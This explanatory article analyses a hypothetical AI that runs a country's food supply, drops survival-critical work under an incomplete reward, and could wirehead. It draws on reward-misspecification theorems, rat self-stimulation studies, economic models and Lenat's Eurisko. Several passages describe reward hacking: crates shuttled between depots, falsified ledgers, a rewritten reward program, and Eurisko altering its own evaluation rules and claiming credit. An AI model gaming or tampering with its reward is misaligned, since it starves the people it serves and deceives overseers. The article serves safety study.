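# Catastrophic risk from AI systems that run essential services and neglect survival-critical tasks

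## What the scenario says and the terms it uses

Catastrophic neglect by an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a hypothetical disaster in which people give the system authority over a service they cannot live without, such as the food supply, and it keeps earning a high score while leaving the basic work undone. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI also look at systems that seize power and at people who use AI as a weapon, but the neglect scenario requires neither. It is harder to determine whether neglect could deprive humanity of its future or would end in a terrible famine from which people recover. Much of the difficulty is in tracing how a flawed score would lead to a lasting loss.

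### A country that scores its food system on shipments

In a hypothetical example, a country's agriculture ministry puts an AI system in charge of planting, storage and transport. The system tells growers what to sow, decides how much grain to keep in silos, and assigns trucks and freight trains, without an official approving each decision. The ministry can't turn "everyone is fed" into a number that a computer can calculate every night, so it picks a number it already has, the market value of the goods shipped.

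For a year or two this goes well. Less fruit rots at the depots, the trucks run full and exports climb. Then the plans gradually shift toward whatever earns more. A hectare of almonds is worth more when shipped than a hectare of millet, so the plans give millet less land. Grain in a silo earns nothing until it leaves, so the reserve shrinks. A truck that spends six hours taking cheap flour to a hill village earns less than the same truck on the port run, so deliveries to the hills become rare. The first people to go hungry are poor families in remote districts, whose food was worth least per truckload. People in the cities notice little until a harvest fails and the silos turn out to be empty, and the score may be at a record high that same week.

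Millet gets more expensive as it gets scarcer, so shipping it would start to score well again, and this would partly reverse the system's neglect of it. But the hill families can't pay much, which limits how far the price can rise, and a new crop takes a season to grow.

The system in this example is a *delegated system*, meaning it has standing authority to decide and act in a service without a human approving each decision. Growing grain and getting it to people is a *survival-critical task*, meaning work whose prolonged failure kills people. The *reward* is the score people use to train or judge a system's behaviour. Shipped value is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a proxy can improve when the thing it stands for does not. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a human example in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. Schools use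 test scores to stand for learning, and some students bribe teachers or break into school computers to change their grades.

*Reward hacking* is scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), the historian Thomas Moynihan and the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg describe a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses, so it pours the fluid down the sink. Swapping millet for almonds also fits the definition, though few people would call it cheating, and a theorem on incomplete rewards gives some reason to expect that kind of substitution. The food system could also hack its reward more crudely, by sending one crate of almonds back and forth between two depots and collecting its value on every trip.

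*Wireheading* is the form of reward hacking in which a system takes control of the reward signal itself. Here, the system would write large figures straight into the shipping ledger and no longer need to move any trucks. Yampolskiy compares this to counterfeiting, because money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter makes money without providing either. Moynihan and Sandberg treat "wireheading" and "reward hacking" as two names for the same fault. The distinction is useful because the system in the crate of almonds example still uses trucks and drivers, whereas a system that can write its own score might stop working altogether.

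The last term, *fallback*, means the people, skills, equipment and stocks that could keep a service going without the AI system. For the food country, that means dispatchers who know the hill roads, district officers who know which villages run short in spring, seed grain, and a full silo. An off switch is not a fallback, because if nobody is left who can route a grain train, a minister who legally shuts down a system that delivers food badly would stop deliveries altogether.

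Delegation need not end this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of whether and how AI failures could grow into the worst outcomes, points out that people who delegate can keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. It also distinguishes the freedom people grant a system from how reliably the system uses that freedom. A system can have broad permissions and still be poor at long tasks. Even a narrow ability is enough to do great damage if the system acts through a powerful interface, such as a national freight schedule.

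### Neglect, takeover, misuse and breakdown

*Neglect* is harm caused by leaving necessary work undone rather than by attack. In a takeover, a system gains control that people did not mean to give it, or keeps control that they want back. The food system does neither. The ministry gave it the trucks and may still have the legal right to take them away. Misuse requires a person with a harmful aim, such as a president who orders the system to starve a rebel province. The system may then be working as its builders intended.

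Ordinary breakdown is the failure most similar to neglect. If the scheduling software crashes, the trucks stop, the shipped value falls to zero and the whole country knows by evening. Under neglect, the trucks keep moving and the shipped value stays high, so officials see nothing wrong in the number they look at first and have to learn about the hill villages some other way.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a poorly specified objective or a reckless institution can produce dangerous behaviour without a hostile machine. They separate several starting points (a misaligned system, harmful human use, organizational failure, and competitive pressure to deploy) because these may have different causes and safeguards. The food example does not fit neatly into any one of them, because people specified the system's task badly when they set its reward, and the ministry let the dispatchers go.

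A sceptic could fairly say that the problem lies entirely with the ministry, since a private contractor paid by the value of its shipments would also have shifted toward almonds. But the AI system's decisions would cover every field and truck at once, and it would replace the many employees who might have seen the empty silo and complained. How much these two differences matter is an empirical question that the example alone cannot settle.

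### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints that would count as the end of humanity's prospects. Even a huge famine is not in itself one of them.

- *Human extinction*: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of this if anyone survived.
- *Irreversible civilizational collapse*: people may survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
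- *Permanent human disempowerment*: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term course, along with every realistic way of getting it back. People might be numerous and comfortable all the while.

The three can overlap, and severe disruption does not by itself establish any of them, however long it lasts. If a society has not recovered after a century, the claim that it never will still needs its own evidence, including an explanation of why it cannot rebuild. The rebuilt society would not have to resemble the present one, because Sienicki and Sienicki ask only whether people could preserve or regain enough capacity for a viable future.

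By this standard the food country is nowhere near an endpoint, because its neighbours can send grain. If most countries ran the same system with the same reward, and the shortfall came everywhere in one bad year, the result could be a *global catastrophe*, a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but from which recovery is possible. An *existential catastrophe* means human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. Anyone who claims that the global shortfall would be existential has to explain why the survivors could not recover.

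Unlike the other outcomes, disempowerment can happen without a famine. Suppose the ministry notices the hill villages and repairs the reward, and everyone eats well for the next sixty years. In that time, the last people who could run the farms and railways die, leaving the country dependent on the AI system. This would still not be permanent disempowerment if people could realistically relearn the work, or build a replacement and switch to it.

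### Older versions of the idea

The fear of depending on a machine that provides everything is much older than AI. Moynihan and Sandberg trace it to Victorian Britain, where the satirist Samuel Butler speculated that people were turning into a sort of parasite on their machinery. The fullest early version is "The Machine Stops", a 1909 short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster. Its characters live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, light and conversation. Each attendant knows one part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. When faults begin (jarring noises in the music, mouldy artificial fruit, foul bathwater), people complain to a committee, but nothing is repaired and they get used to the faults. At the end the Machine stops and the underground population dies.

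Forster's Machine has no reward, and it finally breaks down. But he describes the rest of the problem well, with people who have lost every fallback and who adjust to each small failure until correction comes too late. Although this early version is very bleak, it stops short of extinction. A few people still live on the surface, outside the Machine, and one of the dying characters takes comfort in them.

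The best-known illustration of the other half of the scenario, a reward that crowds out necessary work, comes from experiments on laboratory rats. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever that sent a small current into certain parts of their brains. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of notes for school students, describes the experiment. The 15 rats had three hours a day with the current on and half an hour with it off, for two to four days. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, spent 75 to 92 percent of the time responding while the current was on and 6 to 21 percent after it was turned off. The word "wirehead" comes from a 1969 science fiction story by Larry Niven.

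Writers on AI disagree about whether those rats starved. Yampolskiy writes that the stimulation made the rats lose all interest in food and water and led to "premature death". Moynihan and Sandberg write that no rats died in the original 1950s experiments but that a 1971 study seemed to show self-starvation. The experimental record doesn't fully support either account.

No rat starved in the 1954 experiment. The sessions were short, and the animals ate normally between them. The experimenters later killed all the rats to find out where the electrodes had gone. Norgren (2015), a former graduate student in Olds's laboratory, recalls in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that an earlier rat, the one in which Olds first noticed the effect, died before the tests were finished, but gives no cause.

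The starvation story comes from other experiments, in which hungry rats had to choose between food and the current. HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints a 1956 passage about a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours. Olds put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends and the current available halfway down one arm. The rat stopped at the current every time and never went on to the food. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), Olds let rats press for up to two days without a break. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down, apparently sated.

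*Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1970) gives the clearest account. Rats had access to food for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough to stay healthy. When electrical brain stimulation was also available during that time, they gave up food almost entirely. Olds wrote that they would have starved "but for the benign intervention of the experimenter."

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats the same choice, once with food and once with water. Eight neglected both almost totally, and the other eight kept eating and drinking. The position of the electrode made the difference. Seven of the eight self-deprivers had it in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres running through the base of the brain, and none of the others did. When Rossi and Stutz played each rat's own recorded pattern of stimulation back to it, without any pressing, the rats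 worked for their food about as much as before. So the rats could eat but preferred to press the lever, and the current was not making them feel full. The 1971 study that Moynihan and Sandberg have in mind seems to be an earlier one by the same two researchers and a colleague, which found the same thing for food. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) had already described self-starvation in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*.

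*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a more recent experiment in which rats received current in that same bundle continuously for up to six weeks, with no lever to press. They lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks and then gained weight. The paper presents this as refuting the belief that the stimulation trumps the need to eat, but these rats did not have to give up stimulation to eat. Rossi and Stutz's rats had also kept eating when they received the current without having to work for it.

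Some rats, with the electrode in the right place and very little time to eat, chose the lever over food and would have starved if the experimenters had let them. This is at most suggestive evidence about AI. The AI case is worse in one respect, because a rat that ignores its food gets hungry, which gives it some motive to leave the lever. When an AI system that has been put in charge of the food supply neglects it, other people go hungry, and their hunger doesn't affect the system's reward unless someone has designed it to. Moynihan and Sandberg are wary of the whole tradition. They argue that the older an idea is and the more stubbornly it recurs, the more people should suspect a preconception.

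### The five links

For neglect by a delegated system to end in existential catastrophe, five things have to happen.

1. The reward is faulty. It omits the survival-critical task or puts something else in its place, as shipped value did with feeding people.
2. The system has authority and there is no working fallback. The dispatchers have gone and the silos are empty.
3. Nobody corrects the neglect in time, either because nobody notices or because those who notice cannot act.
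4. People die in very large numbers, which for a global catastrophe means across many countries at once.
5. The survivors never recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence, in which a hazardous process starts and spreads, intervention fails, and then recovery fails. They insist that each step needs its own argument. Even extensive evidence that AI systems hack their rewards supports the first link but not the fifth.

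They also give a simple way to put the last step into numbers. Write *p* for the probability that an AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilization happens at all, and *Q* for the probability that humanity, once it has happened, still avoids all three endpoints. The probability of reaching an existential catastrophe by this road is then

*p* × (1 − *Q*).

For the neglect scenario, the first four links determine *p* and the fifth determines 1 − *Q*. As an invented example, if the catastrophe had a 1 in 100 chance of happening and the chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards were 95 percent, the chance of reaching an endpoint this way would be 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either quantity. They add a separate term for existential outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, which would include the well-fed country that can never take its farms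 back.

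## How an incomplete reward leads a system to drop what people need

The ministry in the food example left out of its score whether its own people eat and whether the land stays fit to farm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a system usually harms what its reward omits instead of leaving it alone. The paper introduces the problem with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

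### Why the omitted things fall to their minimum

In the model, people care about *L* features of the world, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call attributes, and prefer more of each. The reward includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. All attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is used up, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall. The system keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as the resource limit allows.

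Their Theorem 1 is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were still above its lower bound, the system could reduce it slightly without losing any reward and use the freed resource to increase something the reward does count. That would raise its reward, so the state could not be final.

The food country gives a version with numbers. The ministry has a budget of 100 to divide among export crops (*e*), staple food (*f*), and the upkeep of soil and seed (*s*). The true value of a division is

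ln *e* + ln *f* + ln *s*.

Because of the logarithms, the first few units of each quantity matter most, and true value falls without limit as any of the three approaches zero. An even division, 33.3 each, gives the highest true value, 10.52. But the reward is *e* alone, so the system ends up at *e* = 100 and *f* = *s* = 0.

It may get there gradually. Suppose the country starts with too little going to exports, and the system takes equally from the other two.

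| Exports (the reward) | Staple food | Soil and seed | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 10.37 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10.52 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 10.35 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 8.99 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | no lower limit |

For a while the reward and the true value rise together, so an official who judged the system during that time would conclude that the reward was good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a similar curve from a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only two of these in the reward. Whichever two they choose, the site eventually becomes worse than it was at the start.

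### How far true value can fall

Theorem 1 does not by itself prove harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may not be a mistake, since some things are worth giving up. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which true value falls below any given level.

One condition is that, for any level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads out of the set, because either resources run out or true value falls below the chosen level. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The food example meets the first condition if each good is measured by its logarithm,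 so that zero food lies at minus infinity.

The second condition strongly affects the result. Suppose some food and some upkeep remain whatever the system does, because people gather wild plants and save a little seed. If that minimum is 1 unit of each, true value ends at 4.58. If it is 0.01, true value ends at −4.61, and if it is 0.0001, at −13.82.

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the compactness condition is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off. In his example there are two goods, *x* and *y*, true value is *x* + *y*, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. People start with 2 of each, for a total of 4. A system that maximizes *x* alone drives *y* to its minimum of zero and raises *x* to about 4.25, so people gain slightly. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it rules out any true value function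 with a worst possible level. Proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

The second complaint matters for a famine, whose worst outcome is that everyone dies. That is terrible but not infinitely bad, and the logarithms in the example are no reason to think it is.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, Theorem 1 implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. Whether it holds is debatable for many omitted goods, since a country might reasonably give up some variety in its restaurants for a great deal of money. The condition is much harder to dispute for a staple food, because no quantity of almonds makes up for the loss of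 the staple.

The neglect scenario therefore suits this kind of argument relatively well, provided that the minimum is close to zero. In practice, the minimum is whatever people can produce outside the system's control. If farms and seed banks that the system can't touch account for 25 units of food and 15 of upkeep, exports stop at 60 and true value stops at 10.02. This outside production is part of the fallback, so the harm from a bad reward depends directly on how much authority people gave the system along with it. A country can also limit the harm by buying grain with its export earnings, as long as grain is available abroad.

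Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. Without further assumptions about how the system searches, they don't establish how quickly it will approach the bad state.

### Adding food to the reward

The problem remains even if the ministry includes food in the system's instructions. Suppose it requires *f* to be at least 30. The system then chooses *e* = 70, *f* = 30 and *s* = 0. People eat this year, but nobody maintains the soil and there is no seed for the next sowing. By the formula, true value is as bad as before, because one of its three terms still has no lower limit.

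If the ministry also requires *s* to be at least 20, the system chooses *e* = 50, *f* = 30 and *s* = 20. The true value is then about 10.31, compared with a best possible value of 10.52. An evenly divided budget of 93 would have produced about the same value, so the remaining mistake costs the country about 7 percent of its budget.

That is a considerable concession to the reply. The ministry needed a complete list of the things people cannot do without, but only a roughly adequate minimum for each. This is far less than a full account of human values, and it did not require knowing the true value function or the best division.

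Minimum requirements also have weaknesses. The system provides exactly 30 units of food, where the country used to have 40, because producing more would reduce exports. If 30 is just enough in an ordinary year, people will go short when blight destroys a third of the crop and leaves them with 20. If drought cuts the whole budget to 45, no plan can satisfy both requirements, so someone must decide beforehand which one to relax. The ministry also has to choose how to measure food. If it sets a national minimum in tonnes of flour, the system can meet it without sending any flour to the hill villages.

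Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why rewards are likely to have gaps by comparing them to contracts, which also rarely cover everything. Designers fail to foresee some circumstances and decide that others would be too much work to specify. They also want some things that no one knows how to teach a machine. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more. Soil upkeep could be left out for any of these reasons, since its effects are slow and hard to price.

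The ministry might instead put food into the reward as something to trade off against exports, with no fixed minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies rewards that include every attribute people care about and rise with each of them, but trade one off against another at the wrong rate. In what the paper calls an "optimizing state", nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. The paper proves that for any optimizing state, however low its true value, some reward of this kind will drive true value that low or lower. In its example, a restaurant system is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and one such reward leads it to give up satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as it can.

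The food country behaves the same way. If the reward is *e* + 0.9*f* + 0.9*s*, it includes everything, and food counts for almost as much as exports. The system still chooses *e* = 100, because a unit of exports scores slightly more than a unit of anything else.

It is less clear how much this should worry anyone. Cross and colleagues show only that such rewards exist, and they say their model can't give the probability of ending up with one. The shape of the reward also matters a great deal. Suppose the ministry uses ln *e* + 0.5 ln *f* + 0.5 ln *s*, which gives food and soil only half their proper weight. The system then sets exports at 50 and food and soil at 25 each, and true value is 10.35. This mistake is much larger than the one in the previous reward but does almost no harm, because each extra unit of exports adds less to the score, while the last few units of food add a lot. A reward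 based on market value at fixed prices has no such protection. Real prices would move, as the price of millet did in the original story, but only as far as hungry people could pay.

Learning the reward from people's choices may not solve the problem either. Officials who compare plans often favour the one with more exports because exports pay for other things, such as medicine. A learning algorithm can mistake this for valuing exports as an end in themselves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple setting in which a standard method of learning rewards makes this mistake, and a system that maximizes the learned reward then does very badly by the true one. Even a slight confusion of means with ends can be enough to cause this failure in that setting. Like the theorem on trade-offs, this result shows that the failure can occur but does not estimate how often it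 would.

### When people need the omitted good to survive

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner apply Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result directly to human survival. In Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, one of several routes to extinction is a "too narrow proxy". Human consumption has two parts, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and people die without enough of *C*₂. It might be fresh water, a particular nutrient or breathable air. The AI system's objective contains only *C*₁:

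maximize ∫ exp(−*ρt*) *u*(*C*₁(*t*)) d*t*, from *t* = 0 onward,

subject to d*K*/d*t* = *Y* − *C*₁ − *C*₂ − *δK*.

The first line adds up the satisfaction *u* that the system attributes to *C*₁ over all future time, discounting later years at the rate *ρ*. The second line describes how the economy's stock of capital, *K*, changes. It grows by total output *Y*, minus both kinds of consumption and the fraction *δ* of existing capital that wears out. *C*₂ appears only in the second line, where it reduces the growth of capital, so the system sets it to its minimum, typically zero. People die out once *C*₂ drops below the level they need to subsist, even if it stays above zero.

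Growiec and Prettner add a variation in which the system at first can't make *C*₁ without also making *C*₂. People get both goods until the system discovers a technology that makes *C*₁ alone, at which point they die.

The algebra is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. In the model, the system does every economically valuable task better than people. It has already taken over the decisions that matter, and nobody can overrule it. It controls the output of the whole economy, and its objective never changes. A system put in charge of food supply starts with authority over that one service and none of the rest. The model shows where a narrow objective leads if a system has complete control, but not whether ordinary delegation would ever produce that much control.

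It also assumes that the economy no longer needs people. This matters because the best objection to the whole argument may be that a reward often depends on people being alive, since people have to drive the trucks and buy the almonds.

Growiec and Prettner's equations show when this protection would fail. As long as some necessary work still requires people, output, *Y*, depends on their number and skills as well as on capital. Starving them would reduce *Y*, and with it the *C*₁ that the system maximizes. With full automation, output becomes roughly proportional to capital alone, and losing the population no longer reduces either one. Growiec and Prettner don't combine the too-narrow proxy with an economy that still needs workers, but the two can be combined in the food example.

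Suppose that 30 units of food feed everyone, and that 10 of these go to the growers, drivers and dockers on whom exports depend, along with their families. If these workers get only half their food, the country ships only half its exports. Ignoring soil for now, the system's best plan is to spend 10 units on food and 90 on exports. This feeds the export workers and their families but leaves the other two-thirds of the population hungry. If self-driving trucks and harvesting machines later reduce the workers' share to 1 unit, the best plan cuts food to 1 unit as well. The system's need for workers therefore protects only those whose work it can't replace, and automation shrinks that group.

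The need for customers also protects people, but a different group. A reward based on sales gives the system a reason to keep its buyers alive, as long as they bring in more than it costs to feed them. Such a reward is therefore less likely to lead to everyone's death than to the deaths of the poor. In the original example, the buyers are mostly abroad, so deaths in the hill villages don't reduce sales. If every country ran the same system, the deaths of wealthy buyers would lower the reward everywhere. Growiec and Prettner cite a worry that could weaken even this protection, a "production web" of companies that trade with one another and involve no people, so that the customers are machines as well.

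A designer could also build the dependence in deliberately, by multiplying the value of exports by the fraction of the population that is alive. If that fraction falls in proportion to any shortage below 30 units, the best plan provides the full 30, for both workers and non-workers. This is an improvement because the system now loses reward when anyone starves.

The system will maintain the soil only if its reward gives enough weight to future exports. Suppose that skipping upkeep frees 20 units for export this year but reduces next year's exports by 50. The system will do the upkeep if it values a unit exported next year at more than 40 percent of a unit exported this year, and will skip it if the value is lower. Deaths from hunger are also delayed, so a reward that covers only the current quarter may miss most of them. The ministry also has to count the people still alive, and that count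 won't help if the system can alter the register.

### How employers handle work they can't measure

People also neglect unrewarded tasks, and employers have found ways to cope with this. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest.

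Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Without some of that care, the job is worth nothing. They prove that any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to put no effort into that care. The best contract in this setting pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

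The result is this extreme because of two assumptions. The first is that the contractor finds effort equally burdensome on every task, so even a tiny bonus for one task is enough to make the contractor favor it. The second is that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Another result is closer to the soil in the food example. An employee uses a machine that belongs to the firm, and nobody can measure how its condition changes. A bonus for output then leads the employee to stop maintaining the machine, so again the firm should pay a flat wage.

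Holmstrom and Milgrom describe other remedies. A worker who owns the equipment has a reason to look after it. They point to fast-food chains, where people who run their own franchise keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, or forbid activities that compete with the hard-to-measure work.

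Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system that concentrates on the measurable task may damage the unmeasurable one. Some of the remedies also apply to AI. If the ministry puts a separate system with its own budget in charge of food and soil, the export system can't spend that money, which has the same effect as the minimums of 30 and 20.

The flat wage is harder to copy. If an optimizer gets the same reward whatever it does, every plan scores equally, including those that feed nobody. The contractor on a fixed wage does decent work because he knows roughly what a good kitchen is and is willing to provide one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts can work despite being incomplete because law and culture fill in the missing terms, and they propose research on AI systems that could fill them in too. A system trained on a lot of human writing may already do some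 of this. If it understands that a food plan is supposed to feed people and acts accordingly, the pure optimizer these theorems assume is the wrong model for it. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems are utility maximizers. Experiments on how these systems behave are better evidence on this point than more theorems.

### Systems that optimize less hard

All the results so far assume that the system maximizes its reward. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that don't maximize reward, such as *quantilizers*, which choose an action from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best one.

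Suppose the system in the food country treats every possible division of the budget as equally likely, keeps the 10% with the highest exports, and picks one of those at random. On average it would put about 79 units into exports and 10.5 into each of the other two. If it kept only the top 1%, it would put about 93 into exports and 3 into each of the others. The neglect is less extreme than with a full optimizer, but people would still starve.

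The result depends heavily on the pool of options. If the pool consists of plans that experienced officials might have written, nearly all of them feed the hill villages, and so would most of the best tenth. The safety then comes from the officials' habits, which nobody has to write down for the system. The plans also reflect the officials' limits, and a ministry under pressure to raise exports would be tempted to keep a smaller and smaller fraction of the pool.

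Another way to weaken the optimization is to cap the reward, so that exports above 50 units earn nothing extra. The system then has no reason to take the remaining 50 units away from food, but it also has no reason to use them for food. It could leave the money unspent or the fields unplanted and still earn the maximum reward.

Neglect differs from most of the side effects that worry AI researchers because having a system do less doesn't necessarily prevent it. A system that might damage a forest while building a road is safer if it does less, because the forest grows without its help. But staple crops have to be planted, so once people have handed over the planting, a system can leave the fields empty either by doing nothing or by optimizing its reward too strongly. Weaker optimization helps only if something else, such as a minimum requirement or a habit learned from people, makes the system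 do the basic work.

### Changing the reward over time

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the system hold every attribute the reward omits at its current level. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. They concede that this would be hard for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer doubted that holding things constant is desirable. If the environment contains a growing tree whose height is not in the reward, the system would have to keep cutting it back. In the food country, a village that doubles in size would keep getting the same amount of flour. Still, for a survival-critical task, this remedy has an advantage over weaker optimization because it requires the system to keep up the planting.

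Their other remedy is to let people revise the reward, or switch the system off, at regular intervals. On its own this guarantees very little, because in the worst case a system might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in reward, and the only safe response is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, so it gives up an omitted attribute only when it can use the freed resources to gain more reward. People then choose the reward by *sensitivity*, the amount by which true value changes when a little more of the shared resource goes to an attribute. If the reward contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, small increases in reward also increase true value. As the sensitivities change, people have to write a new reward.

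Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. Each reward covers the attributes to which true value is most and least sensitive, weighted as people actually value them, while the system holds everything else constant. In the example, sensitivity is one divided by the amount, so true value is most sensitive to whatever is scarcest. The example starts again from 20 units of exports, 40 of food and 40 of upkeep, where true value is 10.37.

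1. Exports are the most sensitive, and food and soil tie for the least. The ministry rewards exports and food and holds soil fixed. The system moves to 30, 30 and 40, and true value rises to 10.49.
2. The ministry rewards food and soil and holds exports fixed. The system moves to 30, 35 and 35, and true value reaches 10.51.
3. The ministry rewards exports and food again. The system moves to 32.5, 32.5 and 35, with a true value just under 10.52.

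With more rounds, the division can get arbitrarily close to the best one. No single reward included all three goods, but over several rounds the ministry had to consider all three.

Both Neth and the NeurIPS reviewers object that the ministry has to know the sensitivities. That requires knowing the true value function, at least near the current state. If the ministry knew that, it could have given the system the right reward to begin with. If it has never thought about soil, soil won't be on its list of attributes, so checking the list won't reveal that soil has become the most sensitive one.

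Neth suggests a less ambitious version. People write the best reward they can, run the system while things improve, stop it when things get worse, and try again with a better reward. They need only a general sense of whether life is getting better or worse. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement on the starting point, since things might get worse immediately, but it avoids the long decline shown in the table.

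Revising the reward works only if people can tell when things are getting worse, can attribute the decline to the system, and can still stop it. Neth warns that the effects of a bad proxy may be delayed, and that other causes may hide or imitate them. Exhausted soil can give good harvests for several years, and when one finally fails, officials may blame the weather. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also requires that the system not change the world faster than people can revise its reward. A ministry would probably not meet that requirement if it reviewed the score once a year while the system replanned every truck each night.

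## How a system that can control its own reward may stop working

Improving the ministry's reward formula only helps if the system has to move food to earn the reward. A system that can set its own score doesn't have to, and if the ministry added food and soil to the formula, the system could give itself the maximum score for those too. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and what would follow. The system might stop working altogether, or it might put great effort into protecting its score.

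### From the truck to the score

In the food country, the reward comes at the end of a chain of physical events. A truck reaches the port, a scanner measures its load, a ledger stores the tonnage, and a program multiplies it by the price and sends the result to the system as its reward. Engineers can use this reward in two ways. They can run a learning algorithm that makes the system more likely to repeat actions that were followed by a high reward. Or they can build a system that predicts the reward each plan would bring and carries out the plan with the highest prediction.

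The system could interfere anywhere along the chain. It could scan empty trucks as full, write false tonnages into the ledger, or change the program so that every day gets the maximum score. To do this, it needs access, and it must either discover the change by accident during learning or correctly predict what the change would do.

Once the score is at its maximum, real deliveries can't raise it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove this for a simple case. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Tampering is always available and always yields 1, while honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. The system multiplies each later reward by a further factor *γ*, also less than 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Tampering at every step is then worth

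1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*).

Doing one step of honest work and then tampering forever is worth at most

*r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

Each honest step gives the system at least 1 − *r* less reward than setting its own reward to the maximum of 1, where *r* is the most reward an honest step can earn. If *r* is 0.9, the system loses at least 0.1 with every honest step, so a system that maximizes reward never takes one.

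A system that can falsify the ledger and dispatch the trucks on the same night gets a reward of 1 whether or not the trucks move, so the reward no longer favours either choice. The proof therefore doesn't quite show that the trucks stop. If the reward program subtracts anything for fuel, the system earns more by leaving them idle. But the flour still arrives if the system simply keeps doing what it learned earlier.

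A reward's effect also depends on whether the system is still learning. Many language models stop learning once their developers release them. The ministry's score has no special effect on such a model unless the ministry retrains the model on it or instructs the model to raise it.

### Eurisko and the delusion box

The best-known historical case is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s. It was supposed to make discoveries in many fields, and it could revise its own rules of thumb and goals. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. Eurisko had changed its rules for judging results so that making no errors counted as much as making a productive discovery. It could avoid errors by doing nothing, so it did nothing for the rest of the night.

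The food system could also stop working if it came to value "no late deliveries" as highly as making deliveries, because a depot that sends out no trucks makes no late deliveries. A careless ministry could also give the system that goal.

Another of Eurisko's rules searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it seemed partly responsible for their success. Lenat responded by separating the code that judged results from the code that Eurisko could change. Yampolskiy expects this separation to work for systems below human ability. He doubts that it would hold against a much more capable system, which might break the protection itself or get someone else to do it.

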